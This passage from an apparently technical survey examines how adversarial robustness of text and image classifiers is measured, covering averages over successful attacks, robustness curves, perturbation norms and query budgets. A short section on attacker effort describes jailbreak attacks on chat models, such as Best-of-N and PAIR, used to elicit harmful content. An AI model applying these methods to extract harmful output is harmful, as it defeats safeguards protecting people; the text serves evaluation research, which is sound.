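Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to changes of many words. For each text, they draw 5,000 random combinations of permitted replacements, changing up to a quarter of the words, and calculate how often the model stays correct. On IMDB, their attack found a combination that fooled BERT for 89.9% of the reviews they tried it on. Such combinations were usually rare, though, since BERT stayed correct on more than nine in ten random combinations for 90.7% of reviews.

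### Averages that leave out the failures

A failed attack gives no count of the words that had to change, so the usual average covers only successful attacks. In the DeepWordBug run described earlier, the attack changed 15.5% of the words on average, according to TextAttack. That average leaves out the 29 reviews on which the attack failed, where the model was most robust.

This can make the less robust model look better. Suppose an attack may replace up to five words in each of ten 20-word texts, and both models label all ten correctly before the attack. The table shows how many words the attack would have to replace if it had no limit.

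| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Within the limit, the attack fools Model A on all ten texts, changing an average of 4.0 words. It fools Model B on only four, changing an average of 1.5 words. The averages alone make Model A look more robust, although it gets every text wrong after the attack and Model B still gets six right. Percentages give the same ranking, since the texts are equally long and the averages become 20% and 7.5%.

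The average can even fall when a model improves. If, after better training of Model A, the attack had to change six words instead of five in each of texts 5 to 10, it would fail on all six texts. Model A's after-attack accuracy would rise from 0% to 60%, but its average would drop from 4.0 words to 2.5 because the average would no longer include the six highest counts.

Dividing the success rate by the average number of words changed doesn't solve the problem. The attack gets 100 / 4.0 = 25 percentage points of success per word against Model A and 40 / 1.5 = 26.7 against Model B, so Model B still looks slightly weaker because its success rate is divided by the same low average that makes it look fragile. The ratio also gives very different outcomes the same score. An attack that breaks a tenth of the texts by changing one word in each scores 10 points per word, and so does an attack that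 breaks every text by changing ten words in each.

Published results contain similar reversals. Yang and colleagues attacked two models on 1,000 IMDB reviews each, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words. Attacks on the BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions, succeeded on 989 reviews and changed an average of 3.11% of the words. Attacks on BERT succeeded on 899 and changed an average of 2.87%. BERT therefore looks more robust by success rate but less robust by the average share of words changed.

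We can use another of their experiments to see which is right. They tested every permitted combination of up to three replacements on a random sample of 200 texts from each collection, so the result doesn't depend on how well an attack searches. BERT withstood every one-word change on 87.3% of the IMDB reviews, compared with 84.4% for the BiLSTM. For changes of up to three words, the figures were 61.5% and 54.5%. The gaps are small for a sample of this size, and chance may explain part of them, but they all favour BERT.

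The evidence is clearer on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Successful attacks replaced nearly the same share of words on average for both models, 15.1% for BERT and 14.9% for the BiLSTM, which puts BERT very slightly ahead. But this average does not show a large difference between the models. The attack succeeded 84.5% of the time against BERT, compared with 76.4% against the BiLSTM, and the exhaustive test found that BERT withstood every one-word change on only 28.6% of the texts, compared with 43.1% for the BiLSTM.

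Meng and colleagues found the same conflict when they compared two ways of preparing BERT with contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two versions of a text similarly. One method created the second version by translating the text into another language and back, and the other used an adversarial attack. On IMDB, an attack that could replace up to 20 words succeeded against the translation-trained model 93.3% of the time and replaced 4.5% of the words. Against the attack-trained model, it succeeded 84.2% of the time and replaced 3.7% of the words. Meng and colleagues had described a higher replacement rate as a sign of robustness, but they concluded that the attack-trained model was more robust. They argue that the success rates are a fair comparison because both models faced the same limit.

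### Keeping the failures in the comparison

The simplest correction is to record each failure as "more than the limit" instead of dropping it. Model B's results become 1, 1, 2, 2 and six entries of "more than 5". Since the attack replaces whole words, each of those six texts needs at least six replacements. Model B's average over all ten texts is therefore at least (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 6 × 6) / 10 = 4.2 words, which is already higher than Model A's 4.0.

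The same calculation settles the IMDB comparison of Yang and colleagues, at least for their attack. If we count each of BERT's 101 surviving reviews as needing at least 25% of its words replaced, BERT's average over all 1,000 reviews is at least 5.1%. The BiLSTM had only 11 surviving reviews, so its average would be at most 4.2% even if the attack had to replace every word in all of them. BERT is therefore ahead on the average percentage of words replaced as well as on the success rate, whatever the surviving reviews would have needed.

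Counting changed words doesn't settle the comparison by Meng and colleagues. If their averages cover only successful attacks, and the reviews on which the attack failed would need the same share of words replaced for both models, that share would have to exceed about 12% for the attack-trained model to have the higher overall average. In a review of average length, that is 35 words. The attack stopped at 20 words, so the results don't show whether the share is that high.

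Some studies assign a value to failures so that they can calculate an average. When *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* finds no successful replacement for a word, it uses the diameter of the embedding space, which is the greatest possible distance between a word and its replacement. This keeps robust words in the average, but if failures are common, the average depends heavily on the assigned value.

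The median avoids this because it needs only the order of the results. Model A's median is 5 words and Model B's is "more than 5", which gives the same ranking as after-attack accuracy. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) uses medians for classifiers of handwritten digits. It counts a failed attack as an infinitely large change and an image the model already misclassified as zero change. The median is then the size of change at which the model's accuracy falls to 50%.

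One of their measures is the number of changed pixels, the closest equivalent to a number of replaced words. They took the best result from several attacks on each image, and the median was 9 pixels for an ordinary network and 36 for the most robust of their own models. A well-known model that other researchers had trained to resist small changes in brightness across the whole image had a median of only 4. This made it the least robust of the six by this count, though it was among the best against the changes it was trained to resist. A ranking by number of changed pixels, or of changed words, may therefore not hold for other kinds of change.

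*Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes that the median is infinite when the attack finds no adversarial example for more than half of the inputs. If this happens with both models, the median can't rank them. Researchers could then report a lower percentile, such as the number of word changes needed to fool the model on a quarter of the texts. In the ten-text example, that number is 3 for Model A and 2 for Model B, so Model A is more robust on the most fragile texts even though Model B has the higher median. Plotting a robustness curve for each model shows both differences.

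The comparison should also use the same inputs for both models. Attacks usually skip texts that a model already gets wrong, so a more accurate model is tested on more texts. On MR, Yang and colleagues attacked 880 reviews for the BiLSTM and 956 for BERT. BERT's set therefore included at least 76 reviews that the BiLSTM had misclassified or that were left out of its test for another reason. If these were difficult reviews that BERT only just got right, they would lower BERT's average and make it look less robust because it was more accurate. Researchers can limit the comparison to texts that both models get right, or keep all the texts and count an original mistake as zero words, as Schott and colleagues do with images. The choice depends on whether they want the result to reflect clean accuracy.

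If both models were attacked on the same texts, researchers can compare them text by text. Model A needs more replacements on texts 2, 3 and 4, Model B needs more on texts 5 to 10, and they tie on text 1. Each comparison involves a single text, so the tally is the same whether researchers count words or percentages. The tally can also include texts on which the attack failed against only one model. If it failed against both, researchers know only that each model needs more replacements than the limit.

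Keeping only the texts on which the attack succeeded against both models would repeat the original mistake. In the example, those are texts 1 to 4, where the average is 2.5 words for Model A and 1.5 for Model B. Model A is more robust on those four texts, but the averages leave out the six on which the attack succeeded only against Model A.

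## Comparing models over the whole range of perturbation sizes

Testing at a single perturbation limit compares two models only at that limit, and an average perturbation size hides how much the sizes vary between inputs. Measuring robustness as a function of the limit avoids both problems. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting this function, called the robustness curve, instead of reporting the error rate at one limit.

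### From smallest changes to a curve

For an input x, let d(x) be the smallest successful perturbation, and let d(x) = 0 if the model already gets x wrong. The robustness curve is then:

ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs for which d(x) is greater than ε

At a limit of 0, ρ is the model's clean accuracy. As the limit grows, ρ never rises, because a larger limit still allows every smaller change.

The ten texts from the previous section give the following curves, as percentages of texts that each model still gets right.

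| Limit in words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Model A is ahead at limits of one to three words, the models tie at four, and Model B is ahead from five to nine. A test at three words would show Model A ahead by ten points, while a test at five would show Model B ahead by sixty.

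One model is more robust outright if its curve is nowhere lower than the other's and is higher somewhere. Choosing a different limit then cannot reverse the ranking. The other model may still be harder to fool on some inputs, because the curves show shares of inputs rather than individual results. Suppose fooling Model R takes one changed word in text 1 and five in text 2, while fooling Model S takes four in text 1 and one in text 2. Model R's curve is nowhere lower than Model S's, but Model S is harder to fool on text 1.

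An attack that searches for the smallest change gives the whole curve in one run, since researchers can sort the inputs by d(x) and count how many lie beyond each limit. For an attack that works within a fixed limit, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search for the smallest limit at which it succeeds on each input. They also recommend extending the plot until accuracy reaches 0%. With either kind of attack, the curve may be too high, because attacks find only an upper bound on d(x).

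### Models that swap places

Researchers were slow to adopt robustness curves. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) surveyed 22 robustness papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one limit on perturbation size, five for a few limits, and five for a wide range.

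Risse and colleagues tested small CIFAR-10 networks at three limits on how much an attack could change any colour value. Four of the networks were trained with methods meant to make them robust. Adversarial training shows the network attacked images as it learns. KW, named after Wong and Kolter, lowers a guaranteed upper bound on the network's worst-case loss. The two MMR methods push the network's decision boundaries away from the training images. The table shows the percentage of images each network misclassified under attack.

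| Limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MMR with adversarial training | KW | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60 | 38 | 42 | 43 | 54 |
| 4/255 | 99 | 68 | 63 | 57 | 74 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 92 | 84 | 73 | 91 |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst, by only one point, at 8/255. It leads KW by 5 points at 1/255 but trails it by 11 at 4/255 and by 19 at 8/255. Researchers normally use limits in this range for CIFAR-10, so a paper could have reported any one of these rankings without its choice of limit seeming odd.

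A single limit can also influence how developers train their models. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two MMR networks, one for handwritten digits and one for pictures of clothing, changed slope at about 0.1, the limit the developers had used in training. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting. A method that moves the decision boundary just beyond the tested limit gets a good score at that limit without making the model much more robust at larger ones.

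They also proved that which of two models makes fewer errors can change any number of times as the limit increases. For any two finite sets of limits with no limit in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier makes fewer errors at every limit in the first set and the other makes fewer errors at every limit in the second.

The proof uses points on a number line, and a small version needs only seven. Four negative examples lie at −7.5, −7.5, −5.5 and −5.5, and three positive examples lie at 4.5, 6.5 and 6.5. Model M classifies points from −4 upwards as positive, and Model N classifies points from 4 upwards as positive, so both label all seven correctly. An attacker can fool Model M by moving a negative example up to −4, a distance of 1.5 or 3.5. The attacker can fool Model N by moving a positive example below 4, a distance of just over 0.5 or 2.5. Any other successful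 move is longer than 8.

| Limit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by Model M | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors by Model N | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The models are vulnerable on different examples, so whoever builds the data can shape each model's curve separately. The proof shows that such swaps are possible, but not that they are common among real models.

Some crossings between real models' robustness curves have little practical importance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared two CIFAR-10 networks, PGD-AT and TRADES, both trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255. TRADES was more accurate under attack at a limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). The paper concluded that researchers should use robustness curves as their main measure. But a limit of 38/255 is almost five times the usual one, and many images may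 no longer fit their original labels after changes that large.

Risse and colleagues offer a way to check this by measuring how close together differently labelled images are. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest such pair differs by at most 0.27 in any colour value. An attacker who can change each value by half that distance, about 34/255, can turn both images into the same one, which would need both labels. No classifier can therefore be right on every image at 38/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found people disagreeing with the original labels at a much smaller perturbation size, 8/255. The crossing is a poor reason to prefer PGD-AT unless it occurs well below 38/255.

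The sensible range of perturbation sizes also depends on the images. The two closest images with different labels are 0.88 apart for handwritten digits but only 0.07 apart for German traffic signs. A limit of 0.3 is reasonable for the digits, but no classifier could label all the signs correctly under perturbations that large.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) checked how much rankings change in a larger group of 30 image models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They tested each model on 1,000 images and used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten limits on perturbation size. Under ℓ2, the straight-line distance between two images, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the limit changed. Under ℓ∞, the largest change in any colour value, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

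Changes in rank can make small differences look large. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, for example, five of the CIFAR-10 models had accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%, a gap of 16 images out of 1,000. A difference of a few images could move one of these models several places in the ranking.

The curves of some pairs of models don't cross at all. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues label C1 to C20, the curve of C6 lies above that of C9 at every limit under ℓ∞, even though the attacks on C6 used three times as much computation. C6 is therefore more robust than C9 at every ℓ∞ limit, as far as these attacks can show.

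### Reducing a curve to one number

When two models' accuracy curves cross, researchers must decide how much each limit matters before they can rank the models. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) recommends using the area under the accuracy curve up to a chosen maximum limit. When the limit is a whole number of words, the simplest equivalent is to add up the accuracies at each limit up to that maximum.

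In the ten-text example, adding the accuracies at limits 0 to 4 gives 400 for Model A and 360 for Model B. Including limit 5 leaves Model A's total at 400 and raises Model B's to 420. Extending the range by one word changes which model has the higher total, even though the models and the attack are the same.

Dividing these totals by the number of limits gives each model's average accuracy. Over limits 0 to 4, Model A averages 80% and Model B averages 72%. Over limits 0 to 5, they average 67% and 70%. These are the accuracies to expect if the attacker is equally likely to have any limit in the range, so choosing a range means making an assumption about attackers.

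*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) argues that this kind of measure should take into account how the model is meant to be used. If attackers are equally likely to replace one, two or three words of a review and never replace more, Model B's advantage at larger limits is irrelevant, and Model A has the higher expected accuracy, at 80% compared with 67%.

Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a maximum by continuing until every curve reaches zero. Their Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, compares each model with an imaginary one that matches the most robust model in the pool on each image. Write d_f(x) for the smallest successful perturbation that their attacks found for model f on image x. Then:

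- d*(x) = the largest d_f(x) of any model in the pool
- area(f) = ∫ ρ_f(ε) dε, from 0 to the limit at which the imaginary model's curve reaches zero
- DOI(f) = area(f) / the area under the imaginary model's curve

The areas have a simple meaning. With N images, an image on which d_f(x) is 3 raises the curve by 1/N between limits 0 and 3, and so adds 3/N to the area. The whole area is the average of d_f(x), including zeros for images that the model already gets wrong. It follows that

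DOI(f) = the sum of d_f(x) over all images / the sum of d*(x) over all images.

If Models A and B are the whole pool, the sums are 40 words for Model A, 60 for Model B and 64 for the imaginary model. The index is 62.5% (40/64) for Model A and 93.75% (60/64) for Model B.

Averaging over the whole range gives an extra word at a limit of nine as much weight as an extra word at a limit of two. That weighting is a choice, although Scionis and colleagues present the index as a ranking that doesn't depend on a chosen limit. Model B ranks higher because texts 5 to 10 need so many changes. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where along the curve a model is robust, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.

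The index changes some of their rankings a lot and others hardly at all. Under ℓ∞, every CIFAR-10 model that kept any accuracy at 8/255 is within two places of its rank at that limit. Under ℓ2, C8 ranked 14th at the usual limit of 0.5, with an accuracy of 62.2%, well behind C19 with 71.1%. On the index, C8 is third with 73.9% and C19 is eighth with 59.5%. The average smallest change that fools C8 is therefore about 24% larger than the average for C19, although C8 gets fewer images right at 0.5. This gap is too large to be a chance difference between closely matched models.

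Averages can also encourage developers to neglect difficult inputs. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied models that classify many noisy copies of an image and give the most common answer. Like Huang and colleagues' text method, this produces a certified radius for each input, measured here as a distance between images. Researchers often rank such models by their average radius.

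Sun and colleagues deliberately exploited the average radius with a training method that discards difficult images and concentrates on easy ones. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the resulting model had the highest average radius, 0.760, compared with 0.562 for basic training on noisy images. Its clean accuracy was lower than the basic model's, at 59.3% versus 68.7%, and it was also behind at a radius of 0.25, but it was far ahead at a radius of 1, with 38.9% versus 23.7%. Part of the problem is specific to this type of model, because a tiny improvement can increase an image's radius a lot when nearly all of its noisy copies already get the right label. But any average can rise through gains on easy inputs while the model gets worse on hard ones.

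They therefore recommend calling one model better across different certification settings only if it is ahead at every level of difficulty. This demanding standard is close to the rule for being more robust outright, and it often leaves two models unranked. Sun and colleagues found that seven of ten earlier papers that claimed the best results with customised models relied on the average radius without showing an improvement at every radius.

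An extreme case is a classifier that answers "frog" for every image. No change can fool it on a real frog, so its smallest successful change for that image is infinite, which makes its average infinite too. In a test set with ten equally common classes, its robustness curve would stay at 10% for every perturbation size. The index of Scionis and colleagues wouldn't work for a pool containing this model, because the imaginary model's curve would never reach zero. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* describes a measure called ARA that avoids this problem. It counts only the area above the accuracy of random guessing, so the frog classifier would score zero.

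*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) averages a model's confidence scores on the worst-case altered images over a range of limits on perturbation size, instead of counting right answers. This can show that a model is close to making a mistake before it makes one. But models with similar accuracy can produce very different confidence scores. In tests by Li and colleagues, for example, the voting version of SAFER gave scores very close to 0 or 1. So a difference between two models' averages may reflect how they calculate confidence as well as how robust they are.

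### Clean accuracy and the choice of pool

The area also depends on the model's clean accuracy, which is where the curve starts. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that the area can't fairly compare models with different clean accuracies. To correct for this, *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides each curve by the model's clean accuracy, so that every curve starts at 1.

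This correction can favour a model that is worse at every limit:

| | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Total | Total after dividing by clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 60% | 36% | 186 | 2.07 |
| Model Y | 60% | 48% | 30% | 138 | 2.30 |

Model X gives more right answers at every limit, but Model Y loses a smaller share of the answers it originally got right. The plain area extends after-attack accuracy to a range of limits, and the corrected total does the same for the attack success rate, so choosing between the two totals is the same as choosing between those two measures.

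Göpfert and colleagues define another version, the margin curve, which counts any change in a model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. All models' curves then start at the same point, but mistakes that don't change count as robustness, so the frog classifier would have a perfect margin curve.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* shares four authors with the work on the Defense Optimality Index, which compares areas between models without adjusting for clean accuracy. Using the same maximum limit for every model doesn't answer the earlier objection. But clean accuracy affects the index less than it may seem to, because a correctly classified image adds almost nothing to the average if a tiny change can flip the model's answer.

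The index also depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose a third model joins Models A and B, and an attacker has to replace 20 words to fool it on each text. The imaginary model's total rises from 64 words to 200, and the scores of Models A and B fall to 20% and 30%. Their order can't change, because the index divides both totals by the same number. But scores from different pools aren't comparable, so the best ℓ∞ scores, 87.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.9% on ImageNet, don't show that the CIFAR-10 model is more robust. Scionis and colleagues published a fixed pool so that others can compare new models with the same reference.

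With other ways of using a pool, adding a model can reverse the order of two models already in it. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) introduces competitiveness ratios, which measure how close a model comes to the best one in the pool, and one version makes this comparison separately for each attack. Suppose one model keeps 80% accuracy under a weak attack and 20% under a strong one, while another keeps 60% and 35%. If we divide each accuracy by the best one for that attack and average the results, the models score 79% and 88%. If we then add a third model that keeps 75% and 70%, the first two score 64% and 63%, which reverses their order.

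### Measuring the size of an image change

Even a complete curve uses only one definition of perturbation size. Researchers usually choose among four definitions, called norms. The table applies them to two simple image classifiers. The images' brightness values can range from 0 to 1, and all start at 0. One classifier changes its answer when a particular value reaches 1, and the other when the sum of 100 values reaches 20.

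| Norm | How it measures a change | Smallest successful change, single value | Smallest successful change, sum of 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of values changed | 1 | 20 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 1 | 20 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change in any value | 1 | 0.2 |

The classifier that uses 100 values is more robust under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, because an attacker has to make a larger total change. It is less robust under ℓ∞, because the attacker needs to raise each of the 100 values by only 0.2.

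Both are linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the values with a threshold. Göpfert and colleagues proved that switching among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve without otherwise changing its shape. But how much the curve stretches depends on the classifier's weights, so two curves may cross under one norm and not under another, as Risse and colleagues showed with an example. For more complex models, the shape of each curve can change in other ways too.

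A change's ℓ∞ norm is never larger than its ℓ2 norm, so a model that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to some size also withstands every ℓ2 change up to the same size. This guarantees little in practice. The usual CIFAR-10 limits are 0.031 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, so a model that withstands every change within the ℓ∞ limit is guaranteed to withstand ℓ2 changes only up to 0.031.

Scionis and colleagues' results show how much the norm matters. The table gives the DOI ranks of five of their 20 CIFAR-10 models.

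| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 rank | ℓ1 rank | ℓ2 rank | ℓ∞ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Four of the five models rank first under the norm that their developers used in training, but none is in the top ten under all four norms. Even C9, which was trained to resist three kinds of change, ranks only 15th under ℓ∞. A developer who chose C6 for its ℓ∞ score would get a model that is below average against attackers who change a few pixels a lot.

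The ImageNet rankings are more consistent across norms, and the same three models are in the top four under every norm. This may be because all ten ImageNet models were trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. Comparisons may therefore hold across norms better when the models have similar training.

### Curves for text

The number of replaced words is the closest equivalent in text to ℓ0. To draw a curve, researchers need to know how many words the attack had to replace in each text, counting zero for texts the model already misclassified, and which texts the attack failed on. Published averages don't contain this information. If the attack could replace at most 20 words, the curve has to stop at 20.

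To compute a true curve, researchers must first fix the permitted replacements for each word, as Yang and colleagues do. They point out that finding the smallest successful change is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Testing all changes up to a small limit is feasible, but the number of texts to test grows quickly with the limit. With 50 replaceable words and five alternatives for each, there are 250 ways to change one word, 30,625 to change two, about 2.5 million to change three and about 144 million to change four.

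A realistic word-level curve would therefore be exact for the first few limits and uncertain beyond them. At larger limits, an attack gives an upper bound on the curve, and methods that prove a text safe can give a lower bound. Yang and colleagues exhaustively tested a sample of 200 IMDB reviews and found BERT ahead of the BiLSTM. Their tests give exact points at limits of one and three words, but only for that sample.

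Researchers also have to decide whether the horizontal axis should show the number of words changed or the percentage, and this can reverse which model is ahead at small and large limits. In the earlier example, Model Q is ahead at small limits and Model P at large ones if the axis shows the number of words, but the order is reversed if it shows percentages. Two readers could therefore disagree about which model is better against light editing, even when looking at the same attack results.

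A different axis is necessary when models protect against different kinds of edit. Huang and colleagues compared their method, which covers inserted, deleted and replaced words, with RanMASK, whose guarantee covers only replaced words. A radius of two edits covers different texts under each guarantee, so they plotted accuracy against the number of altered texts covered. On the SatNews dataset, their guarantee covered up to 10 billion times as many texts as RanMASK's. This count allows the sizes of the two guarantees to be compared, but it treats every altered text equally, including ones that no attacker would want to send.

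## Measuring the attacker's effort in queries and computation

Attackers have limited time, money and access, so researchers can also compare two models by how much effort an attacker needs to break each one. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, take this idea from computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the computation needed to breach it. They imagine two chat models asked for a defamatory article, one of which complies at once while the other resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts counts both as broken, although the second takes ten times as much effort to misuse.

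Measuring effort also lets evaluators compare attacks whose changes have no common unit of size. One attack may swap synonyms, another may add a string of nonsense, and a third may rewrite the whole request, but evaluators can count how often each one queries the model.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies selling access to models limit requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious ones. On IMDB reviews, TextFooler made an average of 524 queries against WordCNN and 1,134 against BERT. If each query had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of staying hidden would be 59% after 524 queries (0.999^524) and 32% after 1,134.

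### Where TextFooler's queries go

Attacking BERT took 2.2 times as many queries as attacking WordCNN, but about 215 of the queries for each model went to ranking the words of the review. The table lists these queries separately. The totals come from Jin and colleagues, and the other figures are estimates based on their averages.

| Model | All queries | After ranking | Words replaced | Queries after ranking, per replaced word |
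|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 524 | 309 | 7.5 | 41 |
| WordLSTM | 666 | 451 | 11.0 | 41 |
| BERT | 1,134 | 919 | 13.1 | 70 |

Excluding the ranking queries, attacking BERT took 3.0 times as many queries as attacking WordCNN. An attacker worried about detection should still count the ranking queries, since they can raise suspicion as easily as any others.

The attack used about 41 queries per replaced word against both WordCNN and WordLSTM, so the extra queries against WordLSTM are about what we would expect from the extra words it replaced. Treating queries and replaced words as separate signs of robustness would count nearly the same evidence twice.

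BERT's 70 queries per replaced word need another explanation, because TextFooler tries at most 50 replacements for each word. The attack may have tried many words without finding a useful replacement, or the average may include failed attacks. Jin and colleagues don't specify whether it does. TextFooler failed on 15% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. If its successful attacks took 41 queries per replaced word, as with the other models, the failed ones would need to average about 3,100 queries to explain the total. That is enough to try 50 replacements for each of about 60 words, which is plausible for a long review.

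Text length has a large effect too. TextFooler needed an average of only 166 queries to attack BERT on the 20-word film reviews, fewer than it needed to attack WordCNN on IMDB, but this doesn't mean BERT is less robust. Query counts are only useful for comparing models attacked on the same texts under the same rules. Removing TextFooler's sentence similarity check, for example, lowered the average for BERT on IMDB from 1,134 queries to 884.

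### Average cost or a fixed cap

*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) reports average queries for successful attacks only. Its attack uses a separate network to guess which words matter. It also groups similar replacements and tests one from each group when ranking the words. The paper compares this attack with TextFooler and with PWWS, an older attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary database. In each comparison, the new attack uses the other attack's list of permitted replacements. The table shows average queries on IMDB.

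| Permitted replacements | Attack | LSTM | BERT | BERT ÷ LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler | 544 | 1,130 | 2.1 |
| TextFooler's | New attack | 330 | 750 | 2.3 |
| PWWS's | PWWS | 1,429 | 1,584 | 1.1 |
| PWWS's | New attack | 474 | 563 | 1.2 |

Attacking BERT takes more than twice as much effort as attacking the LSTM with TextFooler's replacements, but only 10% to 20% more with PWWS's replacements. Leaving out failed attacks can't explain this difference, because every attack in the table succeeded more than 96% of the time. The effort needed to attack BERT relative to the LSTM depends much more on which replacements are permitted than on whether the search method is old or new.

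The new attack also needed almost two-thirds fewer queries to fool BERT with PWWS's replacements, while its success rate fell only from 97.5% to 96.4%. A measured query count is therefore an upper bound on the number a better attacker would need. Part of the reduction comes from computations that aren't included in the query count, because the attacker runs the extra network and a sentence encoder on their own computer.

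Maheshwary and colleagues also tested fixed caps of up to 2,500 queries per text on 500 texts. With a cap of 1,000, the new attack fooled each model on at least 200 more IMDB reviews than the best older attack did. Using a cap keeps failed attacks in the comparison, whereas averaging queries or replaced words over successful attacks leaves them out.

The average number of queries per successful attack and the accuracy under a query cap can rank models differently. Suppose Model A fails on every text after 400 queries, while Model B fails on half the texts after 100 queries and never fails on the rest. A's average is 400 and B's is 100, so A looks more robust. With a cap of 200 queries, A gets every text right and B gets half right. With a cap of 1,000, B looks more robust because it still gets half right, while A gets none.

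He et al. include failures in the average by counting each one as the maximum number of queries. With a cap of 500, the averages are 400 for Model A and 300 for Model B. With a cap of 1,000, they are 400 and 550, which puts B ahead. This average is the area under a robustness curve with queries on the horizontal axis, so raising the cap can change which model is ahead, just as extending the range of perturbation limits can.

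Even with the same query cap, the choice of attack can change which model takes more queries to break. He et al. tested chat models with up to 100 queries per harmful request. One attack, Best-of-N, sends randomly altered versions of the request. It averaged 37.2 queries against one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and 64.2 against GPT-4o. Another, PAIR, uses a second chat model to rewrite the request based on the target's answers. It averaged 69.5 queries against the same gpt-oss model and 29.2 against GPT-4o.

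### Iterations and queries for image models

Dong and colleagues plot the accuracy of image classifiers against the number of attack iterations or queries, as well as against the perturbation limit. They argue that if the same attack takes 100 iterations to reduce one model's accuracy to zero and 10 for another, the first model is more resistant. They found that the ranking of two defences could change with the number of iterations, just as the ranking of PGD-AT and TRADES changed with the perturbation limit.

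Their results for RSE show why resistance to many queries can be misleading. This defence adds random noise inside the network and averages its predictions. The table compares it with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. All the attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255, and those without access to the network's internals could make up to 20,000 queries.

| Attack | What the attacker can use | PGD-AT accuracy | RSE accuracy |
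|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Output scores | 65.5% | 79.7% |
| SPSA | Output scores | 61.1% | 78.7% |
| NATTACK | Output scores | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| BIM | The whole network | 48.3% | 23.5% |

RSE seems much more robust than PGD-AT under NES and SPSA. Both attacks estimate which direction to move the pixels by comparing scores for slightly different images, and Dong and colleagues think RSE's random noise makes these estimates useless. NATTACK searches differently, and under the same query limit RSE is no more robust to it than PGD-AT. An attacker who can inspect the network does much better against RSE than against PGD-AT.

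So RSE offers some protection against an attacker who can use only NES or SPSA, but its high accuracy after 20,000 queries doesn't show that every attacker would need a lot of queries or computation to break it.

### Equal queries, unequal computation

A query to a large model takes more computation than a query to a small one. For the networks behind modern language models, researchers often use this approximation:

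operations for one forward pass ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes. A forward pass is one run of the network on an input. An attack that uses gradients also needs backward passes, each of which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

BERT has 110 million parameters, so processing a 215-word review takes about 47 billion operations if each word is one token. WordCNN's filters have only 240,000 weights, and applying them to the same review takes about 0.1 billion operations. On IMDB, attacking BERT took 2.2 times as many queries as attacking WordCNN but roughly 1,000 times as much computation, mostly because each BERT query requires far more operations.

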